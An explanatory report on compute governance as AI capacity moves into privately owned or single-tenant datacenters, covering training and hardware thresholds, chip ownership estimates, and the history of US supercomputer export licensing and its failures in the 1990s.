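# Compute governance when AI capacity moves into privately owned datacenters

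## What is compute oversight, and why does it matter who owns the machines?

Compute oversight, also known as compute governance, is the regulation of AI through the hardware that developers use to build and run it. "Compute" means computing power. Governments measure it either as the total operations a machine performs or as the number it can perform each second. Most of the compute behind advanced AI comes from accelerators, which are chips built for the calculations AI requires, such as Nvidia's datacenter GPUs and Google's TPUs. Developers install thousands of them in datacenters, link them with fast networks and operate them as one machine.

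They use these machines for two jobs. Training creates a model by processing a very large body of data and gradually adjusting the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output. Running the finished model, called inference, means computing a response to each new input. A single response takes far less work than training, and one copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips to run. But a popular service has millions of users, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inference already took up most of the world's AI compute. Large accelerators can do either job, and a rack of them looks the same in both cases.

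### Two kinds of threshold

Laws that rely on compute set thresholds and impose duties on whatever exceeds them. A training threshold applies to the total operations used to train one model, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government above 10^26. A hardware threshold applies to the performance of a chip, a machine or a whole datacenter, regardless of what the owner runs there, and is usually measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). The same executive order required companies to report any cluster in a single datacenter capable of more than 10^20 operations per second.

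Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate how a chip's speed relates to the total computation it performs, using the A100, an older Nvidia chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Anyone can read the top speed off a data sheet, but calculating the total also requires a record of how long the chip ran and how busy it was.

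Heim and Koessler defend training compute thresholds as a first filter, an easy way to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. They concede that the proxy is crude, since a small specialized model can be dangerous and better algorithms steadily reduce the compute that a given ability requires. There is also no standard way to count training compute. A recital in the AI Act suggests including everything done to improve a model before release, such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected body of data) and generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total when they wrote. Even a scrupulous developer therefore has to decide what to count,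 and an outsider who wants to check the result needs either the developer's records or an independent way to observe the machines. Heim and Koessler list outside verification among the advantages of training compute, and their example of a verifier is the compute provider, the company that supplies the machines.

### From operations to chips

One line of arithmetic converts a training threshold into hardware:

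number of chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds)

Nvidia's H100 accelerator went on sale in 2022. Nvidia lists its 16-bit speed as 1,979 teraFLOPS, or trillions of FLOP/s, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips two of every four numbers because they are zeros. Without sparsity, the speed is 989 teraFLOPS, or about 10^15 operations per second, as the table in Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs* shows. In practice, chips fall short of that peak because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. The share of the peak they reach is called utilization.

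At 40 percent utilization, each chip completes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in a 90-day run (7.78 million seconds). A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 32,000 chips, and a run of 10^25 needs about 3,200. The larger run needs about 43,000 chips if utilization is 30 percent, but only 16,000 if utilization stays at 40 percent and the run lasts 180 days. Nvidia has since released faster accelerators, so a developer buying in 2026 would need fewer.

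US export law has its own measure of a chip's speed, total processing performance or TPP. The definition stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023); the bureau, BIS for short, is the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of civilian goods with military uses. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate computations per second. In each of these the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is simply the teraFLOPS figure on the data sheet. For the H100 at 16 bits this gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, and the score comes out the same. The rule specifies the speed without sparsity; a reader who took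 1,979 from Nvidia's list would get double the legal value. In the 2023 text a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score, was enough by itself to put a chip in the strictest category of control. A chip that scored at least 1,600 also fell into that category if its performance density, roughly its TPP per square millimeter of chip, was 5.92 or more.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of many chips, and it allows a regulator to set a hardware threshold for an entire site. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a US rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires a license for chips if the exporter knows that they will go to a datacenter providing more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. That is about 760 H100s, which would take more than a year to complete a run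 of 10^25 FLOP on the assumptions above. The cluster threshold in the 2023 executive order corresponded to roughly 100,000 H100s at 16 bits. A hardware threshold can thus be far below or far above the number of machines that a training threshold implies, depending on what the government wants to cover.

### Why regulators chose compute

The case for compute as a point of oversight comes from Sastry and colleagues, who argue that compute matters and that it is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people. The amount used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, because developers kept finding that larger runs gave better models. Compute is also detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and it comes from very few suppliers. Later writers have largely kept this argument. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how governments can lose control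 of military AI, cites the same properties. Each of them looks somewhat different when the user of the chips also owns them.

Large clusters are detectable because they need big buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues put the power draw of a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts. At that rate, the 32,000 chips in the example would draw about 41 megawatts before cooling and networking, and the 3,200 chips about 4. The smaller load is easy to miss because it could be housed in any of the roughly 500 datacenters worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, an estimate cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). That paper favors tracking the chips, from production through resale, over searching for buildings. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that an owner might put a datacenter underground or inside another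 industrial plant. They add that finding an AI datacenter does not reveal which models are on it. The owner of a private facility would have to monitor the machines and report that information.

Compute is excludable because a chip is a physical object, and one user's work on it displaces another's. Anyone who wants to use a chip must possess it or rent time from someone who does, and the possessor can shut a user out by disconnecting the network or the power if necessary. Nobody can recall a published algorithm this way, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. A government can exclude a developer that rents chips by ordering the cloud company to drop it as a customer. If the developer holds the chips itself, the last easy opportunity to exclude it is before they are delivered.

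Officials can quantify hardware by counting chips and reading their specifications. Sastry and colleagues distinguish this from quantifying a model by the compute that went into it, and they point out that the first figure helps with the second, because a cluster's specifications show whether it could have trained a given model. The specifications set an upper limit on the compute available for training. For example, an owner of 3,200 H100s cannot complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. An owner of 32,000 can, but the chip count doesn't show whether the owner did so or spent those 90 days serving a chatbot.

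Several stages of the compute supply chain have few suppliers. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the datacenter GPU market, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing outside China. Concentration among chipmakers helps a regulator no matter who buys the chips, but concentration among cloud companies helps only while developers rent computing power from them.

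### Four ways to hold the machines

Different organizations may own a datacenter's building, guard it, own its computers, secure its software and use its compute. BIS split its export program for trusted datacenters in two for this reason when it revised the program in January 2025, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025). Four ways of dividing these roles cover most cases.

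In the public cloud, many customers rent computing from a company that owns and runs the machines. Under a whole-cluster lease, the company rents an entire cluster to one customer. In colocation, the customer owns the chips and rents space, power and cooling in someone else's building. Under the EU definition reported in Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024), the colocation customer installs and manages its own equipment. EU law uses the term "enterprise datacenter" for one that its user owns and runs for its own computing needs.

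| Arrangement | Who holds the chips | Who knows the user | Who can observe the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cloud | The cloud company | The cloud company, through its customer accounts | The customer in full; the cloud company in outline |
| Whole cluster leased to one tenant | The company that leases it out | That company knows the tenant, though perhaps not the tenant's own customers | The tenant in full; the lessor as far as the lease and the technical set-up allow |
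| Colocation | The user | The landlord knows who rents the space | The user; the landlord can meter power |
| Datacenter owned and run by its user | The user | The user | The user; the electricity supplier can meter power |

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a cloud company can observe about its customers' computing. At a minimum, the company has billing information and basic technical data about how its hardware is used. The paper concludes that this is probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to work out how much compute a job consumed. Without access to the customer's code and data, the company could not determine what data went into a model or whether the customer had run a particular safety test. This view is limited, but it includes the amount of compute, which is what a training threshold refers to, and the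 company is separate from the developer. The paper therefore proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries for the regulator. They would verify who their customers are (known in banking as know-your-customer, or KYC), keep records, check what customers declare and in some cases cut off violators.

A whole-cluster lease preserves this relationship but weakens it. The lessor has only one customer to identify and will know it well. But if the tenant takes bare machines and installs its own software, the lessor may be able to see only power, temperature and network traffic readings. The lessor also has a commercial reason to hesitate before cutting off the tenant, because doing so would empty the cluster. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that exclusive partnerships between AI developers and large cloud companies complicate oversight.

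Colocation reduces oversight further, because the landlord sells space and security and has no reason to keep records of chip use. It can turn off the electricity, but it cannot say how many FLOP went into a model. When the user owns the datacenter, there is no landlord, though some outside information remains. A European Union regulation, for instance, requires operators of datacenters with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing demand, enough for roughly 390 H100s, to report energy and sustainability figures to a European database. A government may therefore learn that a private site exists and how much electricity it uses, but still not know whether its owner trained a model there.

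Heim and colleagues count a company such as Meta, which provides compute mainly to itself, as a compute provider, so that it could not escape the duties by calling its use internal. A law that did the same would cover the owner of a private datacenter, but the developer, customer and record keeper would still be one company, with no second party to report on it. The regulator would again depend on self-reporting, which Heim and colleagues consider unreliable because companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* warns that any provider that keeps the records can become the single source of truth, with the state unable to verify it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) starts from the requirement that a method for detecting large training runs must work without trust in the operator.

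A training threshold is useful only if someone can count the operations used in training. In a private datacenter, the owner may be the only party who can see that count, and the owner's legal duties depend on it. What can a government still learn about such a site, and what can it enforce there?

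## How much AI capacity sits outside the public cloud?

How much these gaps matter depends on how many of the world's accelerators sit in datacenters that their users own or control. Nobody publishes that number. The nearest substitute is an estimate of who owns AI chips by Epoch AI, a research group, based on chipmakers' revenue, company disclosures and analysts' reports. Epoch defines ownership loosely, by control more than by legal title, and counts chips that a developer rents as the cloud company's.

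### Who owns the accelerators

At the end of 2025, five American companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a world total of around 20 million. Chinese companies had just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips and compute they rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers' share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025.

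The 71 percent includes computing that the companies use themselves, so it is not the public cloud's share, even though all five except Meta rent out computing on a large scale. Google's chips serve its cloud customers, its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and products such as search and advertising, and Epoch AI says in *AI Chip Owners* that it cannot tell which of these uses is the largest. When Google trains its own model on its own chips, no outside provider is involved, even though Google also runs a cloud.

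Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) helps to separate the two by estimating chip use by five leading American developers in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute used, in H100-equivalents | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rented from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented from cloud companies |
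| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | Its own |

The three developers that draw on their own group's chips used about 3.2 million H100-equivalents, or about 16 percent of the world total. This means that roughly half of the compute used by the five leading American laboratories already came from somewhere other than an independent cloud company, before Anthropic or OpenAI had leased a campus of its own. These estimates are very uncertain (DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million), and Meta also rents some capacity.

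*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, drawn from company announcements, rankings and web searches. The private share of their total performance rose from under 40 percent to about 80 percent over that period, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. "Private" here means owned by a company, so it includes the machines Microsoft rents out through its cloud. The figures therefore show that business has overtaken the state in AI capacity, but they don't show whether that capacity is leaving the cloud.

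The dataset also covers only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity. It includes about half of Meta's systems and none of Apple's, and it probably covers government machines better than corporate ones, so the true private share may be even higher. It excludes small installations, since a system had to reach 1 percent of the leading machine's performance to qualify, or roughly 2,000 H100s in March 2025. Epoch AI has since replaced the dataset with a directory of individual sites.

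### Developers with their own campuses

That directory shows that one company rarely both owns the chips and uses all of them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts three sites above 800 megawatts of power available to computing equipment in November 2026. The table also includes Meta's two main campuses.

| Site | Power | Owner of the chips | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
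| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW | SpaceXAI | Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceXAI |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 471 MW | Meta | Meta |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | 2,064 MW projected for late 2029 | Meta | Meta |

Elon Musk's company xAI built the best-known private AI datacenter, Colossus 1 in Memphis. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, xAI was the only large stand-alone developer that owned most of its compute. SpaceX has since rented out so much capacity that it now looks more like a cloud company with a few very large customers. In May, Anthropic, a direct competitor, rented all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 GPUs, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Colossus 2 is much larger, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch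 AI's *Colossus 2*, and SpaceXAI shares it with Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool. SpaceX has also agreed to supply computing to Google and the AI developer Reflection, according to Wccftech.

Meta fits the description better. It owns and uses the 536,000 H100-equivalents listed in Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, which are housed in a mix of weatherproof tents, colocation space and ordinary datacenter buildings. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* describes a site still under construction, and outside investors will share ownership of it. But Meta may also lease compute to others. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) mentions reported talks in July to lease Anthropic up to $10 billion of compute over two years.

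Other companies own most of the property at the campuses built for OpenAI. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and will own those at a second large site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) describes campuses that OpenAI itself "owns and operates" as future projects.

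Anthropic's plans show that one "private" datacenter can be divided among several parties. Its prospectus, published in October 2026, describes a program called Anthropic Direct. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the program as essentially Anthropic setting up its own datacenters. Partners find the land and power and manage the buildings, while Anthropic leases the chips for five years at a total rent of $125.2 billion. The first site opened in 2026. According to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of that year, but by June 30 it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin.

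The chips can belong to yet another party. Forkast describes special-purpose companies, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, that buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. For the buildings, Macquarie (2026) announced a platform called Theseus, which its funds will own with GIC, the manager of Singapore's foreign reserves. A law that put reporting duties on "the owner of the chips" could therefore apply to a financing company with no staff on site and no information about what the chips compute.

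### Whole clusters for one tenant

Much of the capacity described as a developer's own is leased from another company as a whole cluster or building. Besides the hyperscalers, the suppliers include neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had 850 megawatts of active capacity according to Epoch AI, probably more than xAI had at the end of 2025. Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and dozens of others are smaller. Neoclouds also serve ordinary cloud customers, and there is no public figure for how much of their capacity is in single-tenant leases.

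The contracts vary a good deal in how much power they leave the lessor over the tenant. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a commentary from Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029, though either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. It also cites a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus of the datacenter company TeraWulf. A lessor with a 90-day exit and other customers waiting can drop a tenant that breaks the rules, but one that has borrowed against 20 years of rent probably can't without a government order.

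### National facilities

Governments can draw on two kinds of AI capacity. The first, traditional public supercomputers, has fallen far behind private systems. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the largest known public system in March 2025, and Pilz and colleagues put its performance at 22 percent of Colossus's. That is equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, or 4 percent of Colossus 2's current capacity.

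The other kind is what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", which is computing that governments outside the United States support or facilitate for national purposes. It made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of it, including some neoclouds. Epoch AI therefore treats sovereign AI as overlapping with its other categories. A government that subsidizes such a facility can require reporting as a condition of the subsidy, but this doesn't help a regulator in another country, who may be the one who is worried.

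### Companies and hospitals with a few racks

Purchases of small clusters by banks, hospitals and manufacturers are the hardest part of this shift to measure. Epoch AI lists these buyers as a category but gives no figure for them. Its other figures put an upper limit on their share, since hyperscalers hold 71 percent of the world's AI compute, China 5 percent and SpaceXAI 3 percent. That leaves about a fifth for these buyers, every neocloud, most sovereign projects and the national laboratories combined.

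Suppose a hospital buys ten servers with eight H100s each. Its 80 chips would draw about 100 kilowatts before cooling. If 10,000 institutions did the same, a regulator would have 10,000 more sites to think about, and those sites would hold 800,000 H100s in total. That is fewer than Colossus 2 holds, and about 4 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

### Is capacity leaving the cloud?

The claim is wrong for the market as a whole. Google Cloud's revenue rose 82 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026 and its backlog of orders nearly quadrupled, according to *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026), a note from the fund manager GSFM. That is one company in a strong quarter, but it is consistent with the hyperscalers' rising share of chips.

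On-premises computing is also growing, but more slowly. Market analysts at Synergy Research Group, in an article carried by longform.social, say that AI has given it "something of a boost" after a long period with almost no growth, but they expect its share of datacenter capacity to fall by at least two percentage points a year, to 19 percent by 2031. Their figures cover all types of datacenter, so the share for accelerators could be quite different. Surveys of companies' plans would not establish that share either, because a firm that moves one application back on-premises counts the same as one that moves everything, and a server maker that commissions a survey has an interest in the result.

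The claim is more accurate for the leading AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all their compute from cloud companies at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) still describes them as mainly cloud customers. But Anthropic expects its Direct program to take a growing share of its investment, and The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reports talks over up to another gigawatt as part of an effort to rely less on cloud providers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026), both developers have also been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. A good deal of capacity can therefore move if these two companies change suppliers.

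### Why own, and what gets in the way

Cost is the most obvious motive, and it depends on how busy the chips are. Ignoring interest and resale value, a buyer recovers the price of a chip after

months to break even = cost per chip ÷ (monthly rent × share of time in use − monthly running cost)

Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for the equivalent of 110,000 GPUs with their supporting equipment, or about $8,400 per GPU, according to Wccftech. Colossus 2 has cost an estimated $35.8 billion for something over 550,000 GPUs, or about $65,000 each. At that rent, buying a GPU for constant use would pay off in about eight months, before electricity and staff. The comparison is loose, since Google may be getting a different model of chip and the rent reflects a severe shortage. A company that needed the GPU only a tenth of the time, and could rent it by the hour at the same rate, would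 spend $840 a month. Buying would then take more than six years to pay off, longer than the five-year term of Anthropic's chip leases. Developers that use their chips day and night therefore have good reason to own them and avoid the cloud company's margin, while most hospitals would need a reason other than cost.

Epoch AI says enterprises buy their own machines for control and data privacy. Anthropic has a similar worry. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its compute and also compete with it. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that these suppliers might put their own needs first or learn about its business from its use of their machines. Governments want national control because a foreign cloud company has to obey its own government.

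Electricity is the main obstacle to building at scale. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, and they expected power to constrain growth before chips or money did. This constraint may push developers to split training runs among several sites. Many developers now install their own generators. Thomas (2026) reports in the *Cleanview Newsletter* that in November 2026 Texas approved 620 gas engines, totaling 2,582 megawatts, for a campus that Vantage is building for OpenAI. The state's governor-elect has said she would pause such permits. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) estimates that on-site gas will supply about a quarter of Anthropic's contracted power.

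A site with its own gas plant depends less on an electricity supplier that could meter it, which can make oversight harder. But the developer needs a public authority's permission before building the plant, and the application reveals roughly how big the site will be.

Cooling and staffing are harder for small owners. An AI datacenter draws about twice the rated power of its chips once servers, networks and cooling are included, and 80 H100s are a heavy load for a hospital building that wasn't designed to house them. Skilled operators are scarce enough that even Anthropic pays partners to run its dedicated sites.

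The campuses and single-tenant leases matter most for frontier training. At 40 percent utilization, Prometheus could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under six days. El Capitan would need a little over two months, so a state with one good public machine could also pass that threshold, though it would be far from matching the largest developers. The hospital's 80 chips would need about 100 years for the same run, and ten years for one of 10^25 FLOP. But they are enough to run a large model. The hospital could download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and run it continuously without any cloud company having a record of it.

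## How did governments license supercomputer exports?

Export officials have dealt with privately owned computers before. In the 1980s and 1990s, American companies sold supercomputers to foreign universities, businesses and government institutes, which installed them in their own buildings. With no cloud company between the machines and their users, the US government relied on export licenses. For the most powerful computers, the licenses carried conditions that applied long after delivery.

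The system grew out of CoCom, a committee of Western governments that met in Paris from 1949 to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union and its satellites. Its members kept a common list of controlled goods, and any member could block another's sale (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). But CoCom did not cover sales to countries outside the Communist bloc, such as India. The United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, reached a bilateral agreement in 1984 to cover those sales. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) describes the agreement as a set of informal guidelines. A working group led by the Commerce Department negotiated with American manufacturers, and Japan set up something similar, though the Americans complained that Japan was more lenient.

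Johnston judges that the arrangement worked until the mid to late 1980s. Manufacturers built few supercomputers, the machines were huge, and a buyer needed the maker's engineers for years, so it was hard to acquire and run one in secret. CoCom dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, gave members no veto over one another's sales.

### What a buyer agreed to

The conditions went into a security safeguard plan, which the buyer signed and the buyer's government certified. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), lists 36 conditions from which officials could choose. At their strictest, these conditions gave outsiders a closer view of a private machine than any cloud company has of its customers today.

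The buyer had to keep the computer in one secure building, with guards and round-the-clock supervision, and could not connect it to outside computers without permission. Nationals of embargoed countries could not have passwords, and nobody could run work for them. Users wrote and tested programs in a "development mode" with limited resources. Before a program could run at full power, the security staff and the exporter's representatives had to certify that it matched the purposes on the license, and after that the user could not change it. The staff could stop a job midway and inspect its output.

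The buyer also had to log who used the machine, when, and how much system time they took, and keep a separate log of each authorized user's project and its purpose. Security staff read the usage logs every day and kept them for at least a year. An independent consultant, paid by the buyer, could audit the site every quarter. US officials or the exporter could inspect it on short notice at least once a year and examine source code and data. A license could also set a monthly limit on processor time. On a machine of known speed, this limits total operations, the quantity now used to set AI training thresholds.

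The exporter did much of this work. It handled all maintenance, controlled the spare parts, and was the only party that could alter the operating system. Officials could require it to keep a remote connection for auditing the work. The exporter thus had roughly the role that Heim and colleagues would give a cloud company, even though the buyer owned the hardware. This was practical for a few very expensive machines but would not have been for thousands of office servers. Banks, insurers and companies that ran reservation systems usually faced fewer conditions.

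Licensing later became more routine. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, about 90 percent of licenses for the more sensitive countries came with a standard plan. If people at another site had full use of the computer, someone responsible for that site might have to sign the plan too. Applicants also had to add the capacity of any upgrade to that of the buyer's existing system, so a 140,000-unit addition to a 69,000-unit system counted as 209,000 units.

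One weakness of the conditions was that, under a February 1994 rule, they lapsed once a computer of that speed no longer needed an individual license. When officials raised the threshold, they therefore allowed new sales without individual licenses and also freed many installed machines from logging and inspection requirements, although general bans on weapons use still applied.

### The MTOPS formula

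Officials needed one number to decide which computers required a license. A 1988 trade law defined a supercomputer by its floating-point speed, but by the early 1990s the government had changed to composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) sets out the calculation in three steps.

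The first step finds each processor's fastest rate, R, in millions of operations per second. The second adjusts for the length of the numbers it handles:

theoretical performance (TP) = R × (1/3 + word length in bits ÷ 96)

For 64-bit numbers the bracket equals 1, and for 32-bit numbers it equals 2/3. The third step combines the processors, starting with the fastest:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

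The coefficients, C, discount every processor after the first, because processors lose time coordinating with each other. For processors with separate memories and a fast enough link, C is 0.75 for the second to the 32nd processor, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th, and 0.30 beyond that.

Suppose a processor completes one 64-bit operation every 5 nanoseconds, or 200 million a second, which gives it a score of 200 MTOPS. A machine with 32 of these processors scores 200 + 31 × 0.75 × 200, or 4,850. Another 32 processors add 32 × 0.60 × 200, or 3,840, bringing the score to 8,690. Under the 1996 rules, an exporter could have sold the 32-processor machine to a civilian buyer in China without a license, but not the 64-processor machine.

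An exporter could work out the score from the manufacturer's specifications before the sale, much as with TPP today. Unlike TPP, MTOPS covered a complete computer, including the links between its processors. The score left out memory access times, which also affect real performance. Computers on an ordinary local network did not count as one machine, which later became a loophole for clusters. MTOPS remained the unit until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it.

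### Four tiers of countries

Accounts differ on the performance threshold that defined a supercomputer before 1996. *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*, a news report on Tech Insider, shows that the Clinton administration announced in September 1993 that it would raise the threshold from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. Some later histories give 2,000 as the level in force, but the Federal Register rule dated February 24, 1994 set it at 1,500, while Washington was still seeking Japan's agreement to 2,000.

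Exports to China and the former Eastern bloc needed a license above 260 MTOPS, a lower threshold than the 1,500 MTOPS that defined a supercomputer. The Federal Register (1994) recorded in May, though, that officials would look favorably on applications up to 1,500 MTOPS.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted the world into four tiers.

| Tier | Main countries | License required |
|---|---|---|
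| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand, Turkey | None |
| 2 | Most of Latin America, South Korea, much of Southeast Asia, Poland, Hungary, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, Vietnam, most of the Middle East | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons users; above 7,000 for everyone |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Nearly all computers, with refusal the normal result |

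The Bureau of Export Administration justified the levels by saying that it expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available abroad within two years and saw a significant number of strategic uses at 10,000 and above. It expected to approve most license applications from civilian buyers in tier 3 for computers above 7,000 MTOPS. Licensing these sales mainly let the bureau learn about them and impose safeguards.

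For computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, the tier 3 rule depended on who the buyer was. The exporter had to record the buyer's name, address and intended use, and Johnston points out that the exporter now decided, instead of the government, whether the buyer was civilian. This was in effect a know-your-customer duty, carried out by a company that earned money only if the sale went through.

### American machines in Russian weapons laboratories

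The weakness of that duty soon became public. In 1996 the Russian atomic energy ministry tried to buy computers from Hewlett-Packard and IBM, but the US government refused the licenses. In February 1997 the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that the ministry had several American supercomputers. Silicon Graphics had sold them without a license to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories. Press reports put their capability at about 4,500 MTOPS, more than twice the military limit.

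Silicon Graphics said Russian officials had told it that the computers were for environmental science. The customer had used its formal name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics. But a 1995 Commerce Department directory and the institute's own website both listed it as a nuclear weapons design facility, which a few minutes of checking would have revealed. Gary Milhollin, a campaigner for stricter controls, called the arrangement a "dishonor system" and said the sale might have stayed secret if Mikhailov had not boasted about it.

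Russia also obtained 16 IBM computers for Arzamas-16, the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. The United States demanded them back. After two years of talks, it accepted their transfer to a new commercial computing center in the same town, which opened in October 1999, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson.

Exports to China raised a different problem. Reports in June 1997 said that buyers there had ordered American computers rated at about 1,900 MTOPS and then added processor boards, which left China with hundreds of machines above 2,000 MTOPS. A Sun Microsystems computer also reached a military research institute in Changsha through a Hong Kong distributor and went back to the United States that November.

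### The 1997 law and its inspections

Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998, which President Clinton signed on November 18, 1997. The act required exporters to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) describes the procedure. The bureau passed the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State within 24 hours, and they had nine days to object. A written objection from any of them turned the notice into a license application. If nobody objected within ten days, the exporter could ship on the eleventh day.

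After shipment, the exporter had until the end of the following month to report the buyer's contact details and the computer's serial number and speed. The Commerce Department then had to verify how the buyer was using each computer, or explain to Congress why it had not.

The law also slowed any change to the notice level. Under *50 U.S.C. Chapter 56*, the president had to report to Congress on whether other countries sold comparable computers, what military uses such computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. A new level took effect 180 days after the report, and Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

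Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, warned of a "bureaucratic logjam". *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*, from Milhollin's Wisconsin Project, countered by citing the Commerce Department's own testimony that companies were exporting only about two such computers a week. This was a good answer to concerns about the ten-day notices, but a weaker one for the inspections, which required someone to travel to each site and persuade the host government to let them in.

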